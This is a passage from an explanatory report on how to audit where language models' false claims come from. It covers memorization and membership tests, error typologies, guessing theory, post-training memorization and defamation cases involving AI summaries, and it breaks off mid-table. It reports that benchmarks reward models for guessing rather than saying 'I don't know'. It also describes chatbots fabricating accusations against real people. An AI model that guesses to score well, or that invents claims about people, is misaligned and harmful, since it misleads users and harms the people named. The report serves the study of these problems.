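Lemley and Cooper also distinguish the model from the product around it. A company can add filters that block certain outputs, so a failed completion test on a public chatbot may show only that the filter works.

### What the context already predicts

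A low loss on a passage can mean that the model memorized it or that the passage is easy to predict. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. The model can do this by knowing how numbers work, even if the full list was not in its training data.

The usual way to separate the two is to compare the model with a reference that has not seen the passage. Morris and colleagues used a good general model for their estimate of storage capacity. Ghosh and colleagues use a second model with the same training data minus the passage, as in counterfactual memorization, but they set a stricter standard. While the second model trains, its loss on the passage first falls, because it is learning the language, and later rises, because it is memorizing other texts. Ghosh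 and colleagues compare the original model with the lowest point of that curve:

contextual memorization = (lowest loss without the passage − loss with it) / lowest loss without the passage

Suppose the original model's loss on the passage is 0.4 after ten rounds of training. The second model's loss is 1.2 at the same stage, and its lowest loss at any stage is 0.9. Contextual memorization is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.56. Counterfactual memorization, which compares the two models at the same stage, is (1.2 − 0.4) / 1.2 = 0.67. If the original model's loss were 1.0, the counterfactual measure would still show some memorization, but the stricter contextual measure would show none. A test that counts every loss below 0.2 as memorized would not count the passage in either case.

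These differences change the results on real training runs. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules and tracked three strings that occurred at different frequencies. Under the fixed cutoff of 0.2, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 rounds, and the others after 10 and 12. Both other measures reversed this order. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so a model can predict much of it without having trained on it, and the model's loss on that string takes longer to fall below what the grammar alone allows.

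As with retraining, the year in the Marr sentence is better evidence than the reason, which a model could predict without having memorized the sentence. Averaging the loss over the whole sentence mixes the two, so a tester should compare losses token by token.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid retraining for every string by using the loss on an unseen string of the same frequency. In an artificial language, strings of equal frequency are about equally hard to learn. An equivalent is much harder to find for a claim about one doctor, which brings back the problem of choosing controls.

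### Was the passage in the training data?

*Membership inference* means judging from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method flags any text on which the model has a low loss. Refinements compare the loss with the text's compressed file size, or use only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Researchers usually report the share of training texts a method catches when its cutoff is set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unseen texts.

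Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, tested eight such methods on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Averaged over seven kinds of text, the methods caught between 8.9 and 18.4 percent of the training texts. The researchers then had the model continue a passage, and repeatedly continue its own output, until its input contained none of the original text. The generated text tended to stay closer to the passage when the passage came from the training data. Adding this signal raised the methods' detection rates to between 20.8 and 24.7 percent.

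When the researchers used the same number of queries on slightly altered copies of each text, the strongest method's score fell from 18.4 to 10.2 percent, so the extra signal doesn't come simply from querying the model more often. They explain that the model responds sharply to the exact text it trained on but not to a near-copy. Results also varied greatly by type of text: even with the new signal, the methods caught only 4.9 to 7.2 percent of posts from the discussion site Hacker News, compared with 72.7 to 76.2 percent of mathematics problems.

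These rates are too low to judge a single document. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 web pages, 100 of which were in the training data. A method that catches 24 percent of the training pages would find 24 and miss 76. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it would also flag 99 of the other 9,900 pages, so about four out of five flagged pages would be false alarms. Łapacz and Pawlak describe their results as statistical evidence and advise combining them with other evidence.

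Membership tests can also fail when the model itself generated the text being tested. *MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026) shows this for image generators. At a 1 percent false positive rate, two membership tests recognized 62.6 and 72.5 percent of the training images of a model called RAR when the other images were unseen photographs, but none when the other images were generated by RAR. A model assigns high probability to its own outputs as well as to its training data, so the tests mistook generated images for training images. RAR also turns images into a compressed code and back, which leaves small traces in every image it generates. Zhao and colleagues used these traces to tell the two groups apart 99.9 percent of the time. Plain text goes through no such step, so this method does not work for written claims.

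The weakness probably carries over. The model output the accusation against Marr, so it is likely to assign it a fairly high probability in all four histories. A membership test on the accusation may therefore be positive even if the model invented it. It makes more sense to test the blog post, which somebody else wrote, preferably using sentences that the model did not output.

### When the choice of probe changes the verdict

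Two reasonable measurements of memorization can disagree even on the same model and the same text. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to memorize *canaries*, invented strings that exist nowhere else. Each canary was a fixed introduction followed by a random 13-token code. They then fine-tuned the model further on unrelated data and used three probes to check whether its memory of the canaries had changed. The first measured the average change in loss over the first 20 tokens, the second did the same over the 13 tokens of the code, and the third checked whether greedy decoding still produced the string.

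| Further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, code only | Strings output exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88%, down from 100% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, unchanged |
| Screenshot tasks, after weak memorization | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, unchanged |

In the first row, the 20-token probe showed no change, although the model no longer output some of the strings. The damage was in the last token of the code, which fell outside the 20-token window. In the second row, the probe suggested that the model was forgetting the strings, but about 99 percent of the change was in the introduction and the code was intact. In the third row, it suggested that the model's memory of the strings was getting stronger, but the loss on the full code had risen and the model could not output any of the strings.

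The effects are small, and Fan and colleagues picked the three cases after the fact from 34 conditions with three runs each. The failures in the first row came from only 3 of the 20 strings, and drawing 16 outputs per string recovered the right answer in 58 of 60 attempts. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often probes disagree in general, but they do show what an audit report needs to include. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting the loss on the whole secret and on each part of the text, whether the model can output the secret in several attempts, and results for decoy strings that were never in the training data. For the Marr claim, the secret would be the details that tie the accusation to her, and a decoy would be the same sentence with another doctor's name or another year.

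### Signals inside the model

An activation probe uses the model's activations, whereas the tests above use its outputs. Researchers record the activations of one layer for many labelled examples and fit a small classifier to them, usually a weighted sum with a cutoff. The probe then gives each new claim a score, and a score above the cutoff is a positive result. Researchers hope that recalling a fact and guessing one produce different activations, even if the sentences look alike.

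The labels used to train such a probe determine what it detects. A probe trained to tell well-known names from obscure ones measures familiarity. In the merged history, "Dr Marr" might look familiar because of the other doctor, and the probe would wrongly suggest recall. In the copied history, Lena Marr might appear on a single blog and look unfamiliar. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could mistake the blog's false accusation for a right answer, because the model learned it the same way it learns true facts and its activations may be similar.

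The curvature of the loss around a single text is a third signal. Łapacz and Pawlak's analysis links memorization to a sharp peak of probability around a text, which fits their finding that altered copies lose the signal. Curvature therefore measures storage more closely than familiarity does. It is unlikely to help with the reworded history, in which the model never stored the sentence.

Evidence from outputs suggests that such signals mostly reflect the model's confidence. More than half of the confident stretches that Wuhrmann and colleagues examined had no match in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues' membership tests could not distinguish a generator's own images from its training images. Activations may hold information that outputs lack, but an error rate measured on right and wrong answers would not show whether they do, because reproduced falsehoods and fabricated claims are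 both wrong answers.

A fair test would need false claims whose origin the researchers control. They could train a model on invented articles, some with planted errors, and collect false answers that repeat a planted error and false answers that no article states. They would match the two groups for the model's confidence and report how often the probe misclassifies each. If the probe did no better than chance on the matched groups, it would be measuring confidence. Until a probe passes a test like this, an auditor should not use its score as evidence of where a claim came from.

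### Cost

| Test | Preparing the corpus once | Testing one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | None, or a text index to confirm matches | One or more short generations |
| Emission probability | None, but the tester must collect unseen controls and score them (5,000 in the Wikipedia test) | One run of the model over the passage |
| Reference comparison | A reference model | One run of each model, or a full retraining for the strict version |
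| Membership inference | None, but the tester needs texts known to be in and out of the training data to set the cutoff | One run, or several generations for the repeated version |
| Activation probe | None, but the researcher needs labelled examples and their activations | One run of the model |

Except for retraining, these methods take seconds on a machine that can run the model. Getting enough access to the model is harder. Anyone can run a completion test on a public chatbot, but the probability tests need the probability of every token, which many companies do not provide, and activation probes need the model's parameters.

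For the Marr claim, these tests can support the copied history if the model continues long stretches of the blog post far more reliably than comparable posts it cannot have read. They cannot distinguish between the reworded, merged and invented histories. A negative result does not rule out copying, because models never reproduce most of their training text word for word. Testing the accusation alone gives weak evidence for any of the four histories, since the sentence is short and the model itself produced it.

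## Where traced false claims came from

Most tests of attribution methods use facts or errors that researchers planted. A few studies instead take false claims that ordinary models produced and look for the text they came from. In the largest, HALoGEN (January 2025), Ravichander and colleagues ran 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on 10,923 prompts, checked the answers automatically, and searched pretraining text for the origin of some of the errors.

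### Three types of error

In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the pretraining data and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that loses its meaning outside its original setting. In a Type C error, the data contained neither. The types combine the answers to two separate questions:

| | The corpus contains the false claim | It does not |
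|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains the correct fact | Types A and B together | Type A |
| It does not | Type B | Type C |

A Type A label therefore shows that the right answer was in the corpus, but not where the wrong one came from. If the corpus held an accurate profile of Lena Marr's uninterrupted work at the hospital and a model still invented the suspension, the error would be Type A. Without the profile, the same invention would be Type C. Type B includes both reproduced falsehoods and accurate statements that the model took out of context.

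### Packages, senators and impossible meetings

The first tracing study examined the packages that Python programs import, which are ready-made collections of code that mostly come from a public index called PyPI. The researchers gave the models 1,085 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and extracted every package that the resulting programs imported. They counted a package as a hallucination if it was missing from both PyPI and Python's official documentation. Of OLMo 7B's 1,767 imports, 149 were hallucinations, with 73 different names among them. The researchers counted an error as Type B if the name occurred anywhere in the corpus they searched.

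| Model | Corpus searched | Wrong names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma, its own pretraining data | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The second study used 500 questions that asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but the models often said yes and named someone. The researchers took the senators' real colleges from Wikidata and sorted the errors into three types. An error was Type A if the corpus contained a Wikipedia article with the correct college, Type B if the senator's name occurred together with the wrong college and at least one of ten sampled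 documents entailed the false claim, and Type C if the name occurred with neither college. Type A errors were frequent for the Llama models.

In the third study, the researchers paired historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked models about their "famous meeting". OLMo 7B described such a meeting in 1,256 of 1,500 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 3. The researchers sampled 100 of these errors from each of three models. An error was Type A if the birth and death dates of both people occurred in documents that named them, Type B if both names occurred in one document, and Type C if the dates of either person were missing. Very few errors were Type B.

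### Which results hold up

Of the models that Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo had published training data. For the others they searched substitutes: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, for the Llama models, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, for the GPT models. A substitute can omit documents that the model was trained on and include documents from outside its training data. The result for Llama 3 70B, 21 out of 29, therefore measures how many of its wrong names occur on the web. Five more or fewer matches would change that result by 17 percentage points, so the figures cannot support a ranking of the models.

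The package study also counted any matching name as a source. One of Llama 2 13B's wrong names was "container", an ordinary English word that is bound to occur in any large corpus. Others, such as "your_module", are placeholders for the reader to replace rather than claims that a package exists. Some were not errors, because they are modules installed by packages with different names. For example, pywin32 installs "win32com", and djangorestframework installs "rest_framework".

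The researchers found similar explanations when they read the matching documents for five names per model. Some names belonged to files inside a single project, some to packages that PyPI lists under another name or that had become obsolete, and some to parts of larger packages or to programs in other languages. A project that imports its own file is accurate, and the model's false claim that anyone can install that file as a package appears in no document. By the definitions used here, such an error is a fabricated claim that contains a familiar name, although HALoGEN counts it as Type B.

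Reading only ten documents per claim biases the senator study against finding sources. If 1,000 documents mention a senator together with the wrong college and five of them state the false claim, a random sample of ten would include at least one of those five only about 5 percent of the time. The same bias could affect HALoGEN's test on news summaries, which used ten documents for each fact that OLMo 7B had added and found no evidence for any of those facts. The rule for Type A is much easier to satisfy, since most senators have a Wikipedia article that gives their college.

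Three findings hold up. Of OLMo's 73 wrong package names, 45 did not appear in its pretraining data. Exact search suits this question because a package name has only one spelling, though the researchers did not search OLMo's post-training data. The senator study shows that a model can get a fact wrong even when the correct fact was in its training data, since any large web corpus includes much of Wikipedia. The invented meetings had almost no basis in the data, even when any document containing both names counted as a possible source. However, the prompts had already asserted that the meetings happened, so the models fabricated only the details. For example, when asked about Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, Falcon 40B wrote that the two had met as television writers and co-written a play in 1965.

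Later work on fully open models no longer needs a substitute corpus, because the OLMoTrace index of Liu, Blanton and colleagues covers every stage of training. But this work has not settled how many false claims are reproduced from training data. ProvenanceTrace checked claims against part of an Olmo training mix, but it looked at only five passages per claim, all from Wikipedia.

Where the corpus is secret, a test on the model can partly replace the search for the correct fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question that a model had answered confidently but wrongly. If any rewording produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*, and if none did, a *confabulation*. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. A semantic illusion resembles a Type A error, because the model can produce the correct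 fact. A confabulation is harder to interpret, since the fact may have been missing from the training data or present and poorly learned. The test also can't detect Type B errors. If a model had thoroughly learned a false accusation from a blog post, it would probably repeat the accusation under every rewording, and the test would label the error a confabulation.

### Guessing at facts seen once

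A model may produce claims with no source by guessing at facts its training data barely covered. Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about this in 2024, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extended it to cover questions and the answer "I don't know".

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. A statement picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being one of those 200, in which case the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. This estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source gives a new birthday, so about 20 percent of further questions will be about a birthday the model has never seen. A guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, so a model that always answers will get about 20 percent of the questions wrong.

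The exact result, for facts of this arbitrary kind, holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once), *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20 percent, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18.0 percent. The paper also proves that some training method can keep the rate to about 20.1 percent, so the bound is nearly tight.

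The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because reducing it lowers the loss. Post-training could teach a model to decline, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, even guessing someone's birthday has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

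The theorem assumes that every training example is true, so every error it predicts is a fabricated claim. Mistakes copied from faulty documents are additional to these. The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model has to get from a text, with a comparison of two decimal numbers, which it can work out.

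Their own work shows that the same gap in the data can also produce new true claims. The original theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, but in science some are far more plausible than others. If 20 percent of a model's plausible guesses are true, it will produce one discovery for every four falsehoods. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models whose training sets contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions on new test cases.

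Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link to false claims directly by training very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of training records seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The false share stayed below the share seen once because δ rose too.

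These models chose each item by looking only at the one before it. If two films had the same director, a model could join the first film's title to the second film's genre and year. Every neighbouring pair in the false record would occur in the training data, but the whole record would not, making it a recombination. In a separate experiment, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned large language models on biographical text. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut these models' rate of false statements by up to 40 percent.

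Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts an error rate over many questions, so it cannot show that a particular answer, such as the Marr claim, was a guess.

### Confident errors from correlations

A pure guess should be detectable, because a model that doesn't know a birthday would probably spread its probability over many dates and give a different one each time. Some fabricated claims don't vary in this way. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (November 2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues showed how a strong pattern in accurate data can make a model confident in a false answer.

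The experiment trained small models on text about half of 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A setting called ρ controlled how strongly a person's surname determined these attributes. At ρ = 0, the surname had no effect. At ρ = 0.9, each attribute followed a fixed rule for that surname 90 percent of the time and was random otherwise. A model that learns these rules will be right about a person who wasn't in its training data roughly nine times in ten, so its confidence is reasonable on average. In the remaining cases it gives a false answer with the same confidence, and no training document contains that answer.

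The researchers then tried to detect the false answers with uncertainty measures and activation probes. Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers also worked less well as ρ rose, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. The probes' failure supports the suspicion that such probes mostly measure confidence.

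The researchers could not set ρ in real training data, so for larger models they estimated the strength of association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the subject of a question and the model's answer by the number that mention at least one of them. If the subject occurs in 100 articles, the answer in 50 and both in 30, the estimate is 30/120, or 0.25. As this figure rose, GPT-5 and three open models rated their own answers as more certain and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors did barely better than chance at telling false answers from true ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because Wikipedia only approximates the models' training data and the researchers did not manipulate the associations.

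If the Marr accusation arose from a pattern like this, the model's confidence would come from the stories about other doctors, and an auditor would be wrong to take that confidence as a sign of copying.

### False claims learned in post-training

All these studies assume that the training text existed before training began, but models also learn from text they write during training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) measured how this affects false claims.

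In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers each question several times, writing out its reasoning before each final answer. A check scores only the final answer, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely, including their reasoning. If the reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, the update also makes the false sentence more likely.

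Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, from the Qwen and Olmo families, on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories and articles, which the models first read in additional pretraining. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement among four options. The researchers put these questions to eight saved versions of the model. The memorization score is the average share of later versions that choose the false statement, minus the result for the last version before the model wrote it. For example, if that earlier version did not choose it and three of the next five did, the score is 0.6, or 60 points. The researchers repeated the procedure with questions not used in training for comparison.

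| Source of the false statements | QuALITY | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts | 5.66 points | 4.01 points | 4.83 points |
| Questions held out of training | 0.47 points | −0.13 points | 0.17 points |

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference on TriviaQA, where the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. When "None of the above" replaced one of the options, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the training update than before. After a second round of training, they still had what they had learned earlier.

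The effect was strongest on hard questions, plausibly because of how the algorithm calculates rewards. For each attempt, it subtracts the average reward across attempts at the same question and divides by the standard deviation. A successful attempt gets a weight of about 2.65 if it is the only success in eight, but only 0.38 if seven of the eight succeed. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare success.

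An increase of about five points is small for any one statement, but many such increases could add up. Choosing an option in a test is easier than producing the claim unprompted, but the probability that the models would write the false statements also rose sharply after the update. Between 25 and 55 percent of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact.

A fabricated claim can become a reproduced one when a model is trained on its own output. No training document contains the false statement when the model first writes it, but once training has used that text, a later answer that repeats the statement is reproducing it. The document may no longer exist, however. Developers can publish the questions used in reinforcement learning, but the model's attempts at answering them are generated during training, and a search can find them only if the developer saved them. Without those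 records, an auditor would find no source and might wrongly conclude that the model had newly invented the claim.

### When another model wrote the source

A pattern can also be traced to a different model. The fullest tracing of this kind concerns stories, so it is evidence about where patterns come from, not about false claims as such. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from different companies write 20,000 stories. Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias" and "lighthouse". Hamilton and Mimno then searched for these words in the data of Olmo 3, whose smaller version was one of the four models.

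The name Elias occurred 4 times per million words in the fiction part of the pretraining data, about 53 in post-training stories and 2,428 in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the eleven words, but the share rose with each stage of post-training, from 3.0 to 8.0 to 10.9 percent. Of the 3,053 stories, 1,803 came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, or from data derived from it.

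Hamilton told 404 Media, a news site, that developers produce much of their training data with models, including other companies' models (*Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Man Elias Thorne*). Searching Olmo's data can therefore find the stories but not explain why ChatGPT wrote them, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. Word counts don't explain the jump from 53 to 2,428 either. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training favours stories without copyrighted characters or adult content, but they did not test this.

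The same could happen with an accusation. Suppose an older chatbot invented the Marr claim, a user copied it into a blog post, and a newer model learned it from there. Text search would correctly identify the blog post as the newer model's source, but someone who stopped there would blame the blogger for the chatbot's invention. An auditor should look for the earliest document that makes the claim and find out who or what wrote it. The auditor would also need to search the older model's corpus separately.

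### A phrase from a scanning error

In 2025, scientists noticed that published papers contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reconstructs the phrase's history, which begins long before language models.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears to have two independent origins. The first is an error in digitizing two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The second is probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the wrong phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017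 and 2019.

To find out when models had learned the nonsense phrase, the researchers entered snippets of the original papers and checked how the models continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, also produced it. By comparing what developers had disclosed about their training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

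The evidence for the scanning error is strong, because the old pages still show the two words side by side in separate columns. The evidence for Common Crawl is indirect. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorize more, so size could also have contributed to the difference in their behaviour. The researchers could not search the training data of the commercial models, and the test does not show whether a model learned the phrase from the scans, the Iranian papers or both.

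In the terms used for the Marr claim, scanning software did the merging and the models copied the result. A search for the exact phrase would correctly find a verbatim match, and only checking the printed page would reveal that nobody wrote it. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. One had faced a contested retraction, and the publisher Elsevier had defended the term in another before issuing a correction. Any of these papers may end up in a later model's training data. Filtering out every page with the phrase would prevent that, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would also remove their own article explaining the mistake.

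## Auditing harmful fabricated claims

Suppose Lena Marr complains to the company whose chatbot made the accusation. The company can block the sentence within hours, but until it knows where the accusation came from, it can't tell whether the chatbot will repeat it in other words or whether the next model will make it too. An audit has to determine whether the accusation came from the prompt (including any web pages that a live search placed there), from a training document, or from the model merging records or following a general pattern.

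The repair depends on the answer:

| Origin | What would remove the cause | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | Training the model to question false premises | Deleting training documents |
| A live web page that makes the claim | Correcting the page, or keeping it out of the search results | Retraining |
| Live web pages that the model misread or merged | Checking each answer against its pages before showing it | Taking down the pages, which are accurate |
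| A training document that makes the claim | Removing every such document before the next training run | Changing the web search |
| No document | Training the model to decline when it lacks the facts | Looking for a document to delete |

A claim that merges two training records belongs in the last row. Deleting one doctor's record would stop the claim, but that record is accurate, and other people who share a name would still be at risk of similar false claims.

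Researchers can edit individual parameters, but Hohensinner and colleagues found no general way to erase wrong information from a trained model. The company will therefore need to filter the chatbot's outputs in the meantime, whether the claim was reproduced or newly fabricated. Blocking everything about Marr would also block true statements, while blocking only the original sentence would let rewordings through.

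### Claims taken from live search

An audit should start with the prompt because it contains few possible sources. A chatbot with live search might fetch a dozen pages for one answer, and an auditor can read them all. All four histories are possible with these pages. One page may contain the accusation word for word or reworded, the model may have merged two pages, or no page may link Marr to misconduct.

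A German court case depended on comparing an AI-generated claim with its linked sources. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). Google's AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes above the search results, then answered that yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices, and mentioned subscription traps and frequent name changes. The first source it linked was a law firm's warning about another company. The Munich regional court LG München I (2026) found that the warning did not mention the publisher and that no linked page connected the two businesses.

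That finding leaves open whether the model merged the law firm's warning with pages about the publisher or got the connection from its training data. Only Google could have checked the training data, and the court didn't need to know where the connection came from.

An overview can also cite a source that does not contain the claim. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint alleges that an overview in May 2025 described Keene as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article did not contain this claim. In *Black Bird*, a television series based on Keene's story, he befriends a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, in prison. Hall, not Keene, has a life sentence, so the software may have confused the two men. If Google kept the passages the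 software retrieved, they would show whether it did.

Even if the accusation appears on a retrieved page, the model may also have learned it in training. To check, the auditor can ask about Marr 100 times with search on and 100 times with it off. If the accusation appears in 90 answers with search and none without it, correcting the page should be enough. If it appears in 30 answers without search, the model can also produce it from its parameters.

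The user's wording also matters. A Google spokesperson, quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. The invented meetings in HALoGEN are an example, since the prompts asserted that the meetings took place. In the Munich case, though, the word "scam" came from Google's autocomplete.

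### An order of steps

The following order puts quick, inexpensive steps first, and the audit can stop as soon as the origin is clear.

1. Save the answer, the whole conversation, the date, the model version and the retrieved pages. The Munich publisher had copies of the overviews from 20 and 26 January 2026. It needed them, because Google's software had begun to produce different text before the court ruled.
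2. Split the accusation into its parts and check each one with the hospital. If Marr was suspended in 2019 over working hours, only the reason is false, and the audit should look for the origin of the reason.
3. Ask the chatbot about Marr again in neutral words, with and without live search, and note which details recur.
4. Ask the same question about other little-known doctors, including some who don't exist. If the chatbot accuses many of them, it is probably following a pattern. If it accuses only Marr and always gives the year 2019, it has probably stored something about her, although models can also be consistent about a claim they inferred from correlations.
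5. Search every stage of the training data for "Marr" and read whatever turns up. Then search for near-copies of the accusation, and for the claim by meaning, in case a document misspells the name.
6. If a document makes the accusation, find out when it appeared and who wrote it. A blog post from after the training cutoff cannot be the source, and an earlier chatbot may have written an older one. Look for every other copy before deleting any.
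7. If no document makes the accusation, look for its parts, such as a second Dr Marr, and measure how often the search misses sources for claims of this kind.
8. Use influence scores, if the developer will compute them, to help choose between a merged claim and an invented one. Retrain without the suspected documents only if the stakes justify the cost.

In the copied history, the audit would end at step 6, after a few minutes of searching and some reading. The reworded history would take longer but could also end there. In the merged history, step 7 would probably find the other doctor's record. If the accusation was invented, the auditor has to go through every step and still gets a probability rather than a definite answer.

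If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, leaving out the suspected documents adds almost nothing to the cost. The new run would show whether the model still makes the accusation, but it is a poor test of what caused the accusation, because the developer will have changed many other things too.

### Why absence is harder to prove

One blog post is enough to show that the accusation has a source. Anybody can check that the post predates the training cutoff and gives the same person, year and reason. The model could still have invented the same sentence independently, but this is less likely when the details are more specific.

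To show that a claim has no source, an auditor has to search the data from every stage of training, including the attempts the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which the developer may not have saved. If the developer built on another company's open model, the search has to include that company's training data too. The search method must also rarely miss a source when one is present.

If an auditor can search 80 percent of the training data and the search finds 90 percent of the sources in it, the audit finds 72 percent of all sources. It would miss a claim that appeared on only one blog 28 percent of the time. If the claim appeared on five sites and the audit missed each one independently, it would miss all five about 0.2 percent of the time. An empty search is therefore better evidence that the data contained no widely repeated rumour than that it contained no single obscure post.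 The difference is smaller in practice, because sites that copy one another use similar words, so a search that misses one is likely to miss the rest.

A company that wants to blame the web therefore needs only one page containing the accusation, while a doctor who wants to show that the model invented it needs the entire corpus, which the company holds. The difference is smaller when the model uses live search. The Munich judges, for example, only had to look at the pages the overview had linked.

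### What an error rate means for one person

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 false claims, of which the model reproduced 400 from training documents and fabricated 600. A search of the training data finds the source of half the reproduced claims and wrongly reports a source for 10 percent of the fabricated ones.

| | Search reports a source | Search reports no source | Total |
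|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced falsehoods | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Fabricated claims | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 77% | 73% | |

Finding half of the sources is a realistic or even generous assumption. The best method Li and colleagues tested found about half, and it searched only a few thousand invented articles and their variants.

Before any search, a claim picked at random from the thousand has a 60 percent chance of being fabricated. If the search finds no source, that chance rises to only 73 percent, because the search also finds no source for half of the reproduced claims.

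A person can correct the wrong hits by reading 260 documents. If the reader catches all 60, every remaining hit is right, and the 60 claims join the "no source" group, which then contains 800 claims, 75 percent of them fabricated. Reading the hits does not help with the 200 missed sources, because nothing identifies them. A second search that also finds half of the sources, and errs independently of the first, would cut the misses to 100. It would also produce more false hits, and "no source" would be right 83 percent of the time. A single search would have to find 93 percent of the sources for "no source" to be right 95 percent of the time.

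The results also depend on what share of a model's false claims are reproduced from its training data, which nobody has measured reliably. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims were reproduced, 94 percent of the same search's "no source" results would be correct, but only 36 percent of its hits would be.

These percentages describe a batch of claims, so none of them is the probability that the model invented the accusation against Marr. Her case is not a random draw from the batch, because her rare surname makes sources easier to find than for a doctor named Smith. An expert witness who told a court that the accusation was "73 percent likely" to be fabricated would be applying the batch's average to a case it may not fit.

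The auditor could get a better figure by testing the search on claims like hers. They could take 300 statements about little-known doctors from the corpus, have someone reword them, and count how many of the original documents the search recovers. If it recovers all 300, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of such claims. With a miss rate of 1 percent, "no source" would be right more than 99 percent of the time in the illustration. However, the test depends on how well the statements are reworded, and it does not cover data the auditor never received. An audit report should give the miss rate, the false-hit rate and the assumed share of reproduced claims, so that a judge can see the basis for the verdict.

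### Who can search what

Few people can carry out step 5 on the most widely used chatbots. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that tracing requires both the model's parameters and its data sources, and that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

| Access | Who has it | What an empty search shows |
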